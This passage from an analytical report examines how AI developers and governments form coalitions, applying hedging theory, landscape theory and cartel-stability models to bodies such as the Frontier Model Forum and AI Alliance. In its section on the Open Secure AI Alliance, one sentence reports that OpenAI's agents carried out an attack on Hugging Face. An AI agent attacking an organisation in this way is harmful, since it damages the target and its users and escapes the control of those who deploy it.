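Meta's ties to the AI Alliance and the Forum look more like a hedge. It helped found the Alliance, which promotes open models, and about five months later joined the Forum, whose founders mostly sell closed ones. If future rules favoured closed models, Meta would be in a group with the companies likely to shape them, and if they favoured open models, it would have helped lead the other camp. But Meta may simply have wanted the Alliance for open software and the Forum for information about threats. If one camp clearly won, whether Meta kept its membership in the other would help distinguish the two explanations.

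SAFA, the standards body that three of the Forum's members are planning, could provide another test, because its rules would overlap with the Forum's work on information-sharing and best practices. Founders who kept the Forum only as insurance would probably stop funding it once SAFA is secure, while those who value its research and threat exchange would probably stay. Any exit could be slow, because members may have already committed funding. If Amazon's and Meta's three years of funding run from the date they joined, for example, both are committed until May 2027 regardless of SAFA.

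### Middle powers between Washington and Beijing

Governments face a clearer rivalry than companies do, since the United States and China both want other countries to use their technology. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes two ways middle powers respond. The members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) try not to align with either power. Other middle powers, including South Korea and Britain, are building more of their own AI industry so that they depend less on anyone else.

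Vietnam has a long record of the first approach. When a Chinese oil rig in disputed waters set off a crisis in 2014, Vietnam publicly criticised China's coercion but kept talking and cooperating with it. Vietnam's 2019 defence white paper rules out military alliances, foreign bases, siding with one country against another, and using or threatening force. But it leaves Vietnam free to develop defence ties with any power if another country threatens its sovereignty. Kuik treats this combination as hedging because Vietnam avoids choosing a side in advance but keeps a fallback.

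Vietnam is trying to make itself useful to the AI supply chain. According to Liu, it wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% within ten years. If both powers came to rely on Vietnamese plants, both would have a reason to stay on good terms with Vietnam. But a poor country with a strong manufacturing sector would probably want these jobs even if the two powers were friends. The plants would also offer little protection if they relied on customers and equipment from only one side. The strategy is therefore consistent with hedging but doesn't show that Vietnam is hedging.

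In the mid-2010s, Kuik and Rozman found that South Korea, a US treaty ally, hedged lightly in economic matters, such as its approach to China's new infrastructure bank, and more heavily in security. It hadn't yet decided whether to host an American missile defence system that China opposed, and it wanted Beijing's help in restraining North Korea. They concluded that how much a country hedges can vary greatly between policy areas.

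The same is true of South Korea's position in AI. It signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration, which is hard to describe as refusing to take sides. Yet South Korean companies also have a large stake in China's chip industry, since South Korea and Germany together purify about 69% of the silicon for China, by Liu's figures. South Korea's own AI programme could serve as a fallback if the United States, China or another country cut off its access. In 2019 Japan, another American ally, restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing domestic suppliers. That experience gives South Korea good reason to want some capacity at home, even if it never expects to leave the American side.

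Domestic politics also affects how much a state hedges. In Kuik and Rozman's comparison, Malaysia hedged more lightly against China than Singapore did, although Malaysia had a territorial dispute with China. Trade with China mattered to Malaysia's ruling coalition, and closeness to Washington risked alienating Muslim voters. A second tie might therefore hurt a government at home, a risk that an outsider could easily overlook.

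### A multinational developer

Hedging leaves a country dependent on suppliers it can't control, even if there are two of them. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that middle powers build a frontier developer together, much as European countries built Airbus. The memo, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, compares four strategies:

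| Strategy | Performance | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind the frontier | The supplier can restrict or end access | Low at first, with lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind closed models | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Support national companies | Behind the frontier, with scattered efforts | Partial, perhaps with foreign owners | High, because each country duplicates the work |
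| Build a developer together | Competitive, if members pool enough resources | Members govern it and have guaranteed access | Shared |

Their concern about losing access proved justified seven months after the memo, when the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. A country with its own frontier developer would have had an alternative.

Whether middle powers could build one is much less certain. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. The other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000, about one fourteenth as much. The European Union plans five large computing centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap if the centres open on time and American companies don't expand as quickly.

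Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. They warn that these figures are unreliable and note that Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times their estimate of $1.1 billion for that year. A partnership that budgeted for the lower figures could fall behind before releasing anything.

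The memo's case on talent is weaker than it first appears. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people born elsewhere who have spent their careers at American companies. They might move for good salaries and a public mission, as the memo suggests, but their birthplace is weak evidence that they would.

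A more basic problem with the partnership as insurance is that it would depend on American chips, as the memo acknowledges. Suppose losing access to American models would cost a member 10 and has a 20% chance of happening, an expected loss of 2. A partnership that costs the member 1 and always provides a substitute is worth joining. But if half of those cut-offs also stopped chip exports and left the partnership unable to provide a substitute, membership would save only 1 and the member would break even. This somewhat overstates the danger, because chips already in Europe would keep working, so an export ban would mainly stop the partnership from keeping up rather than shut it down.

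Abecassis and colleagues argue that acting now preserves the members' options. If AI progress stalls, the data centres will still serve national needs, and if it doesn't, members will have their own models. They concede that only a developer near the frontier would free the members from dependence. A partnership that ended up two years behind would have useful buildings and trained staff, but its members would still have to import the best models.

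The proposal would not replace hedging for some time, because its members would need American or Chinese models while they built their own, and perhaps afterwards. Liu suggests a cheaper kind of protection. Countries could form small coalitions around parts of the supply chain that others need, rather than trying to reproduce all of it. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips. A multinational developer would reduce the harm from a cut-off, whereas control over an essential component makes a cut-off less likely, because the other side would suffer too. This deterrent works only if the governments involved are prepared to threaten their own exporters' sales.

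### Making the explanation testable

Scholars can read hedging into almost any mixed policy after the fact. An article from T.wai, the Torino World Affairs Institute, asks "which countries are not hedging?" Pure balancing and pure bandwagoning are rare, so if everything between them counts as hedging, nearly every state is a hedger and the label explains very little. Australia shows how much depends on the definition. Kuik and Rozman's collection describes it as siding with the United States while hedging increasingly heavily against China. Kuik's later work, which relies on newer defence documents, classifies it as clearly balancing. Australian policy hardened in between, but the earlier combination of labels would have fitted a wide range of conduct.

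The T.wai article proposes a stricter test. A state would count as hedging only if it was responding to a possible future danger rather than an immediate threat, and its signals left open what it would do if that danger arrived. Malaysia and Indonesia pass this test, but Singapore, which many scholars regard as the typical hedger, may not, because it has made fairly clear that it would work with the American military.

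The cost model earlier in this section has the same weakness. If a company joins both bodies, we can say it thought the contest was close. If it joins one, we can say it saw a favourite, and if it joins neither, that switching late was cheap. To rule anything out, a researcher would have to write down four things before the company acts:

- which bodies are rivals, in the sense that the success of one would make the other largely useless;
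- what membership costs, including staff time and the displeasure of other partners;
- what it would cost to join the winner late, including lost influence over its rules;
- how likely each body is to prevail, according to forecasts from people who don't know what the company will do.

With the costs of 1 and 5 used earlier, it would be evidence against hedging if a company joined only one body at even odds, or kept renewing both memberships after forecasters gave one body a 95% chance. The researcher would also have to allow for contracts that delay an exit, and set the longest acceptable delay in advance.

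Assessing how governments hedge requires a further measure, because nobody publishes what a government would lose by offending Washington or Beijing. According to UKM, the Malaysian university where he works, Kuik argues in his 2026 book *Theorizing Hedging* that a state's decision to hedge depends on how certain it is about its main threat and its main ally's support. A state that is sure of both has little need to hedge.

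American restrictions in June and September 2026 gave allies new reason to doubt that support, at least for AI models. If Kuik is right, the allies that had relied most on American models should add more fallbacks afterwards than those that already had alternatives. A researcher could check this by comparing each ally's suppliers, testing agreements and spending on domestic AI in May 2026 with those a year later. Programmes that began before June would not count, since South Korea and Britain might have expanded theirs without the restrictions.

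## Predicting who sides with whom

Hedging works only if an actor can belong to several bodies. If it has to pick one, its best choice depends on what the others pick, so a forecast has to predict all their choices together. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett proposed a way to do this in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). A researcher estimates each actor's size and how well each pair gets along, then calculates which groupings would last. The method doesn't predict when a body will form or how strict it will be, but its forecasts of who joins what can be tested against what happens.

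### Size, rivalry and switching

Landscape theory gives every actor *i* a size, *s*ᵢ, and every pair a propensity to work together, *p*ᵢⱼ, which is positive for friends and negative for enemies. An actor's frustration is the sum of *p*ᵢⱼ × *s*ⱼ over everyone on the other side, so friends on that side raise it and enemies lower it. The energy of a line-up is the sum of each actor's size times its frustration. The theory is named for a landscape in which each point is a possible line-up and its height is the energy. Actors switch sides one at a time, lowering the energy with each switch, until they reach the bottom of a valley, where no single switch would lower it further.

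*A Game-Theoretical Model of the Landscape Theory* (Le Breton, Shapoval and Weber, 2020) expresses the same idea as a payoff, the sum of *p*ᵢⱼ × *s*ⱼ over the members of an actor's own bloc. With two blocs, the versions are equivalent because an actor's ties to everyone add up to a fixed total, so a larger sum in its own bloc means a smaller sum in the other.

Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, adapted the theory to companies that sponsor technical standards. They assume that a firm gains more from a larger alliance and less from one that contains more of its rivals, especially close ones. A firm's payoff can be written as the total size of its allies, minus *a* times the size of the distant rivals among them and *b* times the size of the close rivals, where *b* is larger than *a*. A close rival of size *s* therefore adds (1 −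 *b*)*s* to the payoff, which is a loss when *b* is above 1. The predicted line-ups are the Nash equilibria, in which no firm would gain by switching alliances on its own.

At least one such line-up always exists if each pair's propensity is the same in both directions. Whenever a firm switches because it gains, the sum of all firms' payoffs, each multiplied by the firm's size, goes up. This is because the firms it leaves and the firms it joins together gain as much as it does, when payoffs are weighted in this way. The number of possible line-ups is finite, so the moves must eventually stop.

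If players' feelings about each other aren't mutual, they may never stop switching sides. Le Breton and colleagues give the example of two players, one who wants to be with the other and one who wants to be alone. Whether they are together or apart, one of them will want to change that.

An example with four firms shows how a forecast works. Firms A, B, C and D have sizes 5, 3, 2 and 1, and A and B are close rivals. An ally of size *s* is worth 0.5*s* to a firm, or −0.6*s* if the two are close rivals, so A is worth −3 to B and B is worth −1.8 to A. The firms can divide between two bodies in eight ways, counting the case where all four join the same one.

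| Line-up | A firm that gains by switching |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D together | B, from −1.5 to 0 |
| A, C, D against B | None |
| A against B, C, D | C, from 2 to 2.5 |
| A, B against C, D | B, from −3 to 1.5 |
| A, C against B, D | D, from 1.5 to 3.5 |
| A, D against B, C | C, from 1.5 to 3 |
| A, B, C against D | B, from −2 to 0.5 |
| A, B, D against C | B, from −2.5 to 1 |

The only stable line-up leaves B by itself. B is willing to share a body with C and D, but they prefer A because it is larger. If A starts alone and the other three start together, C moves to A, and D follows. The size-weighted total of payoffs rises from 11 to 13 with C's move and to 17 with D's, where it stays.

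If a close rival is instead worth +0.2*s*, B gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 by joining the others, which raises A's payoff from 1.5 to 2.1. All four end up in one body, and no other grouping is stable.

The forecast changes before rivals start to like each other. C and D together are worth 1.5 to B, so B will join them as long as its loss from sharing a body with A is smaller than that, which means less than 0.3 per unit of A's size. If the loss were 0.2*s*, all four would share a body even though A and B would each be better off without the other. Two rivals' presence in the same body therefore doesn't show that either welcomes the other, since one or both may be tolerating the other for the sake of the remaining members.

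### Unix companies and European states

In the 1980s many computer makers sold their own versions of Unix, an operating system that AT&T had created, and programs written for one version often wouldn't run on another. Two alliances formed in 1988 to sponsor competing standards. AT&T and Sun Microsystems led Unix International. Apollo, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Hewlett-Packard and IBM helped found the Open Software Foundation.

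Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues tested their theory on nine companies, these six plus Intergraph, Prime and Silicon Graphics. They gave each company a size, which represented the weight it would bring to an alliance. They counted two companies as close rivals if both specialised in technical workstations, like Sun and Apollo, or if both sold a general range of computers, like IBM and DEC. A specialist and a generalist counted as distant rivals.

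Nine companies can divide between two alliances in 256 ways, and only two of these were stable. Both split each group of close rivals, as the theory implies. Sun was on the opposite side from the other three workstation specialists, and DEC and Hewlett-Packard were on the opposite side from AT&T, IBM and Prime. The two line-ups differed only in which part of one group joined which part of the other. One came close to the actual alliances. It correctly put Sun with AT&T, but it also put IBM there, although IBM had helped found the other side.

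Cutting 256 possibilities to two is impressive, but a forecaster in 1988 would still have had to choose between them, and the theory offered little basis for judging which was more likely. The other stable line-up was badly wrong, since it put Sun with DEC and Hewlett-Packard against AT&T.

The exact strength of rivalry may affect the forecast much less than whether rivalry outweighs the gain from size. If a company neither gains nor loses by allying with a distant rival, the formula compares only how much close rivalry the company would face on each side. Doubling the penalty for close rivals then doubles every difference between the sides but doesn't change any company's choice. If the penalty is so small that companies still gain by allying with close rivals, the formula puts all nine companies in one alliance.

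Evidence from the modem market suggests that rivalry can outweigh the benefit of a common standard. In the 1990s, internet providers were offered two incompatible standards for 56K modems, which connected homes to the internet by telephone. Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2005) found that a provider was less likely to adopt the standard that more of its competitors had adopted. People in the industry had expected the reverse, since everyone would benefit from settling on one standard. The split lasted until a standards organisation stepped in.

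Axelrod and Bennett also applied landscape theory to seventeen European states before the Second World War. They estimated how well each pair would work together from ethnic conflicts, border disputes and the two countries' history, among other things. Seventeen states can form two blocs in 65,536 ways, of which two were stable, according to Le Breton and colleagues. One was roughly the wartime division between the Axis and the Allies, but with Poland and Portugal on the wrong side. The other set the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Greece against the rest of Europe.

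The theory takes the idea of minimising energy from physics, and it has drawn criticism from that field. In *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"*, Galam objects that Axelrod and Bennett confused a model of disordered magnets in which all the pairwise forces can be satisfied at once with one in which they conflict, which physicists call frustration. Galam argues that the theory is of the first kind but that they discussed it as if it were the second, so most of their conclusions don't follow. *Response to Galam's Comment* defends the theory by pointing out that its predictions compared well with what happened.

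That reply doesn't answer the objection, since a model can forecast well even if its explanation is wrong. But the objection doesn't invalidate the calculation either. The four firms above include a conflict of the second kind, because C gets along with both A and B while they oppose each other, and the procedure still finds the stable line-up.

Two cases also provide little evidence. The nine companies were not independent tests, because each company's choice depended on the others', and the same is true of the seventeen states. Axelrod and his colleagues knew how both contests had ended when they decided which rivals were close and which conflicts counted. Nothing suggests that they adjusted these judgements to fit the outcomes, but only a forecast made in advance could rule that out.

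### Close rivals in the same forum

According to the formula for product standards, the Frontier Model Forum should not have formed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of its four founders in 2023, offer general-purpose models to many of the same customers. Microsoft, the fourth, also sells AI products, but it was OpenAI's largest investor, so the two were partners as well as competitors. If, for example, four firms of size 1 are each worth −0.6 to one another and all join the same body, each loses 1.8 and would do better by leaving.

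The AI Alliance fits the theory more easily. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. Its launch statement, which called open and transparent innovation essential, lists companies such as AMD, Intel, Oracle, Sony and Stability AI alongside NASA, CERN, the Cleveland Clinic and many universities. A hospital or physics laboratory adds to an alliance's size but competes with almost no other member. By April 2026, when the AI Alliance (2026) announced a project to train open frontier models jointly, it had more than 200 member organisations.

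Even so, AMD and Intel are close rivals in processors, and both joined. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did not. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* lists it among the notable absentees, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. The theory can explain this because larger rivals are a greater deterrent to joining. If AMD has size 1, Intel 2 and Nvidia 10, sharing a body with Intel reduces AMD's benefit from joining by 1.2 at the earlier rate of −0.6, which fifty other members could make up for. Sharing one with Nvidia would reduce it by 6. But these sizes are invented, and because the theory can explain both Intel's presence and Nvidia's absence after the event, testing it requires sizes fixed beforehand.

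The Forum is the harder case, and one could count it as a failed prediction. A defender of the theory would reply that a rival is more valuable in a safety body than in a contest between product standards, where a rival that shares your standard can take your customers. Your nearest competitor may be the most useful member of a safety forum because its models resemble yours, so a weakness it has found is probably one you have too. Its conduct also matters to you because of the shared danger and shared reputation discussed earlier. Any of these reasons could turn −0.6 into +0.2.

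Le Breton and colleagues point out that, mathematically, if every pair has a positive propensity, the line-up with everyone in one body is stable and no group of members can gain by leaving together.

This defence is too easy to make if we can decide whether rivalry brings firms together or keeps them apart after seeing who joined. We should test it with a separate prediction, and the obvious one is that close rivals will join the same safety bodies but not the same product bodies. The second half of that prediction fails, because five of the Forum's six members belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose protocols are product work.

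Patents provide a second counterexample. In April 2026 the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) announced that its members would license to one another patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. Its founding board members are Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Such a pool is meant to prevent costly lawsuits, and a close competitor is more likely than a hospital to own a patent that blocks a developer's product. Meta's membership therefore makes the pool more valuable to Anthropic, even though neither company joined for safety. The announcement did not name Google or OpenAI as founders, so the pool does not bring all the rivals together.

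The Unix alliances may have been different because each hoped to defeat the other. A company that joined one was betting against the other's standard, and rivals had reason to choose different sides. The Forum has no equivalent opponent. The AI Alliance could succeed in promoting open models while the Forum went on exchanging information about threats, even though *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) described the Alliance as a challenge to the dominant AI companies.

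The Forum is therefore better evidence of where landscape theory applies than of whether it is true. The theory predicts little about a body whose members lose nothing when another body does well. It might apply to a standards authority like SAFA if a competing group of developers set up a second authority with different tests, and customers or governments accepted only one of the two. That would show whether close rivals still preferred to join the same body.

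### Open against closed release

A simpler predictor, which leaves out rivalry, is whether a developer publishes its models' weights. On the day the AI Alliance launched, Fortune (2023) wrote that the industry had split into camps over openness. One camp believed that open release encourages innovation and transparency, and the other that it invites misuse.

Florian and Galam's *Optimizing Conflicts in the Formation of Strategic Alliances* describes a similar idea in a model by Galam, where two alliances have distinct characters, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did, and each actor naturally belongs to one or the other. Pairwise ties still matter, but a shared character also gives every member a reason to join. Suppose that in the four-firm example A and B are both closed developers, the only body is one for closed developers, and membership adds 2 to each of their payoffs. B's payoff from joining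 the others rises from −1.5 to 0.5, so it joins. A gets 1.7, which is still better than leaving. The two close rivals end up in the same body, although their rivalry lowers their payoffs as much as before.

The six companies below founded either the Forum or the AI Alliance. The last column refers to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 companies to develop open tools for defending against AI-powered cyber attacks.

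| Developer | Side in December 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance at launch | Open Secure AI Alliance at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | Founder | No | No |
| Google | Closed | Founder | No | No |
| Microsoft | Closed | Founder | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed | Founder | No | No |
| IBM | Open | No | Founder | Yes |
| Meta | Open | Joined in May 2024 | Founder | No |

Openness perfectly separated the members of the Forum from those of the AI Alliance in December 2023, but so did the difference between leaders and challengers. The Forum's founders had the most advanced models or close ties to a company that did, while IBM and Meta, in the Alliance, were trying to catch up. A challenger that sold closed models would help distinguish the two explanations, and Amazon and Inflection were roughly in that position. If the wish to catch up united the Alliance, both had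 a reason to join. Neither did, and Amazon later joined the Forum. This favours openness as the explanation, but there are only two cases, and small companies may have stayed out for unrecorded reasons.

Meta belonged to both bodies, which may have been a hedge. Its dual membership is hard to explain if developers choose a side, but easier if the two bodies had different conditions. A company needed frontier models to join the Forum and a commitment to openness to fit well in the Alliance. Meta had both, IBM lacked frontier models, and OpenAI lacked the commitment to openness. This explanation accounts for all six companies without assuming that any of them took sides. It works less well for xAI, which had frontier models by 2026 and still hadn't joined the Forum, so capability alone doesn't predict which companies will want to be members.

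The Open Secure AI Alliance provides a fresh test because the labels in the table predate it by more than two years. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's New AI Security Alliance Unites Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM* reports that the attack on Hugging Face partly inspired the alliance. Closed models had struggled to tell the company's investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia and its partners concluded that security teams need models they can inspect and modify.

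*NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the alliance. *Tehnološki velikani ustanovili zavezništvo za varno umetno inteligenco*, from the Slovenian news site 24ur, adds Google to the absentees and describes all three as makers of closed models. IBM joined. Openness predicts these choices well. But Microsoft, a founder of the Forum, also joined, and Meta was not on the list of founders, even though that same week it had signed a letter from Huang supporting open-weight models.

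Openness therefore places four of the six companies correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get at least four right about 34% of the time, so this is hardly any evidence that the labels predict anything. Some of the successes also have other explanations. Google designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack that the new alliance was responding to.

The new alliance isn't evidence for the rivalry formula either. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete directly in cybersecurity, are both founding members, as are Cadence and Synopsys, the two leading makers of chip-design software. Each founder is contributing an existing open-source technology, so it gives up little. According to 24ur, the alliance said in its announcement that the world needs closed models as well as open ones. That makes it sound more like a group of companies with a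 use for the same tools than one side in a contest.

The "open" and "closed" labels are also imprecise. Fortune reported critics' complaints that many supposedly open models aren't very open and that "open" had become a marketing term. IBM did not release the weights of its own Granite models until 2024, so in December 2023 it was open more by declared policy than by practice. Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some models while keeping their best ones closed. Microsoft publishes small models of its own and sells access to other companies' closed ones. A researcher who wanted Microsoft to count as a success could relabel it as open, raising the score to five out of six.

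Companies can also change sides. In August 2026, two weeks after Nvidia's alliance launched without Meta, International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) reported that Meta would open-source Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models. If openness determines which alliance a company joins, Meta should now be more likely to join the open one. But causation could run the other way, since a company may open a model to gain allies, win customers or respond to Chinese competitors. The article's headline mentions competition with Chinese models. If the same pressures drive both release policy and membership, release policy will appear to predict membership without causing it.

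A forecast based on openness would work best if it considered only how a company releases its most capable model, as of a date fixed in advance. Even then, openness should best predict membership in bodies that exist to promote open models, where the link is close to true by definition. It explains little about who joins a body that is neutral on openness, such as the Coalition for Secure AI, which both Google and Meta sponsor.

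### Exclusive membership, admission and group moves

Landscape theory puts every actor in exactly one bloc. That assumption was reasonable for states at war, but it fits AI developers poorly because their memberships overlap so much. It can fail even for product standards, as when some companies joined both camps in the contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD, two formats for high-definition video discs. *Why are some coalitions more successful than others in setting standards?* (M'Chirgui, Chanel and Calcei, 2010) tries to explain why they did, and observes that standards coalitions increasingly consist of rivals that cooperate and compete at the same time.

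Allowing double membership can change the forecast. In the four-firm example, suppose C and D may each belong to A's body and B's body at once and get the full value of their allies in both. Neither then has a reason to choose between the rivals, so B is no longer alone, although A and B still don't share a body. A researcher who recorded only one membership for each firm would miss this. The theory could accommodate double membership by treating each decision to join as a separate choice with its own drawbacks, but then we could infer little about one body's members from another's.

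The theory also assumes that any firm can join whichever bloc it likes. But the Frontier Model Forum has entry conditions, so a company outside it may have stayed away by choice or may not have qualified. This matters most when the attraction isn't mutual. A small developer might gain a great deal from the leaders' information about threats and have nothing to offer them in return. The theory's guarantee of a stable line-up doesn't cover such a pair. If the leaders can refuse entry, the line-up can still be stable, because the small developer can't follow them into every bloc they join. But then the members' preferences determine the line-up, and we can't infer from it what the outsider wanted.

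Finally, Axelrod and Bennett let actors switch only one at a time, but real companies often move together. Suppose E and F are partners, each worth 3 to the other. They share a body with G, who is worth 0.5 to each of them, while H, who is worth 2 to each, is in another. G and H would each lose 5 by sharing a body. E has a payoff of 3.5. If it moved to H's body alone, it would get 2, so it stays, and F stays for the same reason. If they moved together, each would get 5. No firm wants to switch alone, but the line-up could collapse if E and F agreed to move together.

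Le Breton and colleagues extend the theory to any number of blocs and let several members of one bloc move to another together, provided that no bloc takes in newcomers from two different blocs at once. They prove that there is always a line-up that withstands all such moves, again if propensities are the same in both directions. If members of different blocs may also combine and move wherever they like, a stable line-up may not exist.

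Three members of the Forum, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are planning SAFA together, which is the kind of move this extension was built to predict. A forecast based on single switches would have missed it, because each company would surely rather be in the Forum with everyone else than in SAFA by itself.

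## When members merge, split or leave

Landscape theory lets actors change sides, alone or together, but assumes that the actors themselves never change. The economic models that treat a joint body as a kind of treaty make the same assumption. Finus observes in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (2008) that almost all of these models take countries as the players and ignore how each country reaches its decisions.

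The assumption suits treaties fairly well. States rarely break up, and when they do, governments can negotiate who inherits their obligations. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol in 1992 that made all four of them parties to its START nuclear arms treaty with the United States.

AI developers can merge, split or lose most of their staff to a rival within months, and there is no settled custom for which company then has which obligations. A merger changes how many members a joint body has, how much each contributes and which of them compete. A safety promise can also end up with a company that has hardly anyone left to carry it out.

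### What makes a coalition stable

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, as long as everyone else stays where they are. Economists first applied these two conditions to cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, by d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, found that all firms gain when some form a cartel, but that firms outside it get a disproportionate share of the benefit. They get the higher price without restricting their own output.

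Even so, an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel. A cartel can grow one firm at a time for as long as outsiders gain by joining. If an outsider gains by joining a cartel of four, no member of the resulting cartel of five would gain by leaving, because the firms are identical. Since the number of firms is finite, this growth must stop at some size, where no firm wants to join or leave.

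Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied similar reasoning to treaties. Because no third party can enforce a treaty, it lasts only if each country finds it worth keeping. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* adds that a country can usually withdraw by giving notice, after which it no longer has to comply. Penalties for breaking the rules therefore achieve little unless something also discourages members from leaving. The Frontier Model Forum has the same weakness, since a member that dislikes a new rule can leave, though it may still owe the rest of its three years of funding.

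### Five firms and one merger

Suppose each of five identical firms can make a safety effort that costs it 2.5 and gives all five a benefit of 1 each. No firm will make the effort alone. The members of a coalition all make it if they gain from it as a group, and otherwise none of them does.

Two members would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so they do nothing. Three members each get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while each outsider gets 3. This coalition is stable. If a member left, the other two would stop and the leaver would get nothing, and an outsider that joined would see its payoff fall from 3 to 1.5. A coalition of all five would give each firm 2.5, but any of them could get 4 by leaving. (Having no coalition is stable too, because one volunteer can't change anything.)

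According to *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* (Kolstad, 2014), the stable coalition in games like this is the smallest one whose members gain by contributing. The table shows why this is discouraging.

| Cost of each effort | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain to all five firms | Total gain if all five contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
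| 1.5 | 2 | 7 | 17.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When safety takes little effort, two firms are enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the other three free ride. All five join only when the effort is barely worth making. Barrett similarly concludes that countries often find it hardest to cooperate when they have the most to gain. Wide membership is therefore poor evidence that a body achieves much.

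In this example, each effort again costs 2.5, A, B and C are members, and D and E are outside. A merges with D, and the merged firm stays in the coalition. It counts double, so it makes two efforts at a total cost of 5 and gets a benefit of 2 from every effort anyone makes.

| | A and D together | B | C | E | Efforts made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
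| After the merger, if all members stay | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| After B leaves | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

The merger raises the number of efforts to four, so B no longer has to stay to keep the others going. B leaves because it gets 3 by leaving and only 1.5 by staying. The merged firm and C carry on. C would have liked to leave as well, but if both left, the merged firm would stop and they would get nothing. The industry ends up with as much safety effort as before the merger, but the coalition has one fewer member.

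The merger moves the burden from B to the merged firm, which loses D's free ride. A and D together end up 2.5 worse off, so they would merge only if they expected to gain at least that much commercially. They would also be tempted to say that A's promise covers only A's old business.

That narrower reading would reduce the safety effort. Suppose only A's old business contributes, but the merged firm still benefits twice from each effort. If B leaves, A's business and C make two efforts at a total cost of 5. These bring the merged firm 4 and C 2, so together they still gain 1, and the merged firm can compensate C for its loss of 0.5. B can then leave and get 2 instead of 0.5, and the industry makes two efforts, down from three. A membership rule covering any business a member acquires would prevent this, but the Forum's published terms include no such rule.

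This example is consistent with Kolstad's finding that a country's size doesn't affect its incentive to form a coalition, because a merger changes more than how much a firm can contribute. It also gives one owner two firms' worth of benefit from each effort, which makes that owner more willing to continue after others leave.

### Holding a larger coalition together

Members can discourage exits by keeping some benefits to themselves. In the example, a firm that leaves the coalition saves 2.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own effort, so it gains 1.5 if the others carry on. If members also received exclusive threat information worth more than 1.5 to each, no firm would leave and all five would join.

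Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and they used the prospect of trade restrictions against Russia when it threatened not to comply. Barrett explains that the threat was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members. AI developers could try to copy this by refusing outsiders access to their models, but a joint refusal would create antitrust problems.

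Firms may also look further ahead than the simple stability test assumes. Finus describes a stricter version, called farsighted stability, in which a firm considers the whole chain of departures that its own exit might start. Suppose an industry has six equal firms, all of them members, and each gets 3.5. A firm that left would get 5 if the others stayed, but members would keep leaving until only three remained. The first firm to leave would then get 3, so it does better by staying. If a merger reduces the industry to five equal firms, the same calculation gives 2.5 for staying and 3 for leaving, and the full coalition collapses.

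Real people also cooperate more than these models predict. Kolstad cites an experiment in which two players each got 2 if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 7 and left the other with 1. Only 15% cooperated when mutual cooperation paid 4, but 70% did when it paid 6. Executives answer to investors and may behave differently. Kolstad also finds that concern for others can make stable coalitions smaller, even though it makes cooperation worthwhile in more circumstances. A group of safety-minded founders would therefore not necessarily attract more members.

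### When a merger pays

The example assumes that A and D merge. Whether two rivals would want to merge depends on how the remaining firms respond.

*Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980) uses a model of competition from the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each firm decides how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as fixed, and the price falls as total output rises. If the market's size is defined as the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of making one unit, each of *n* identical firms earns a profit of 1/(*n* + 1)² times the square of the market's size.

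| | Firms 1 and 2 together | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Firms 1 and 2 merge, and firm 3 keeps its output the same | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Firms 1 and 2 merge, and firm 3 adjusts its output | 0.111 | 0.111 |

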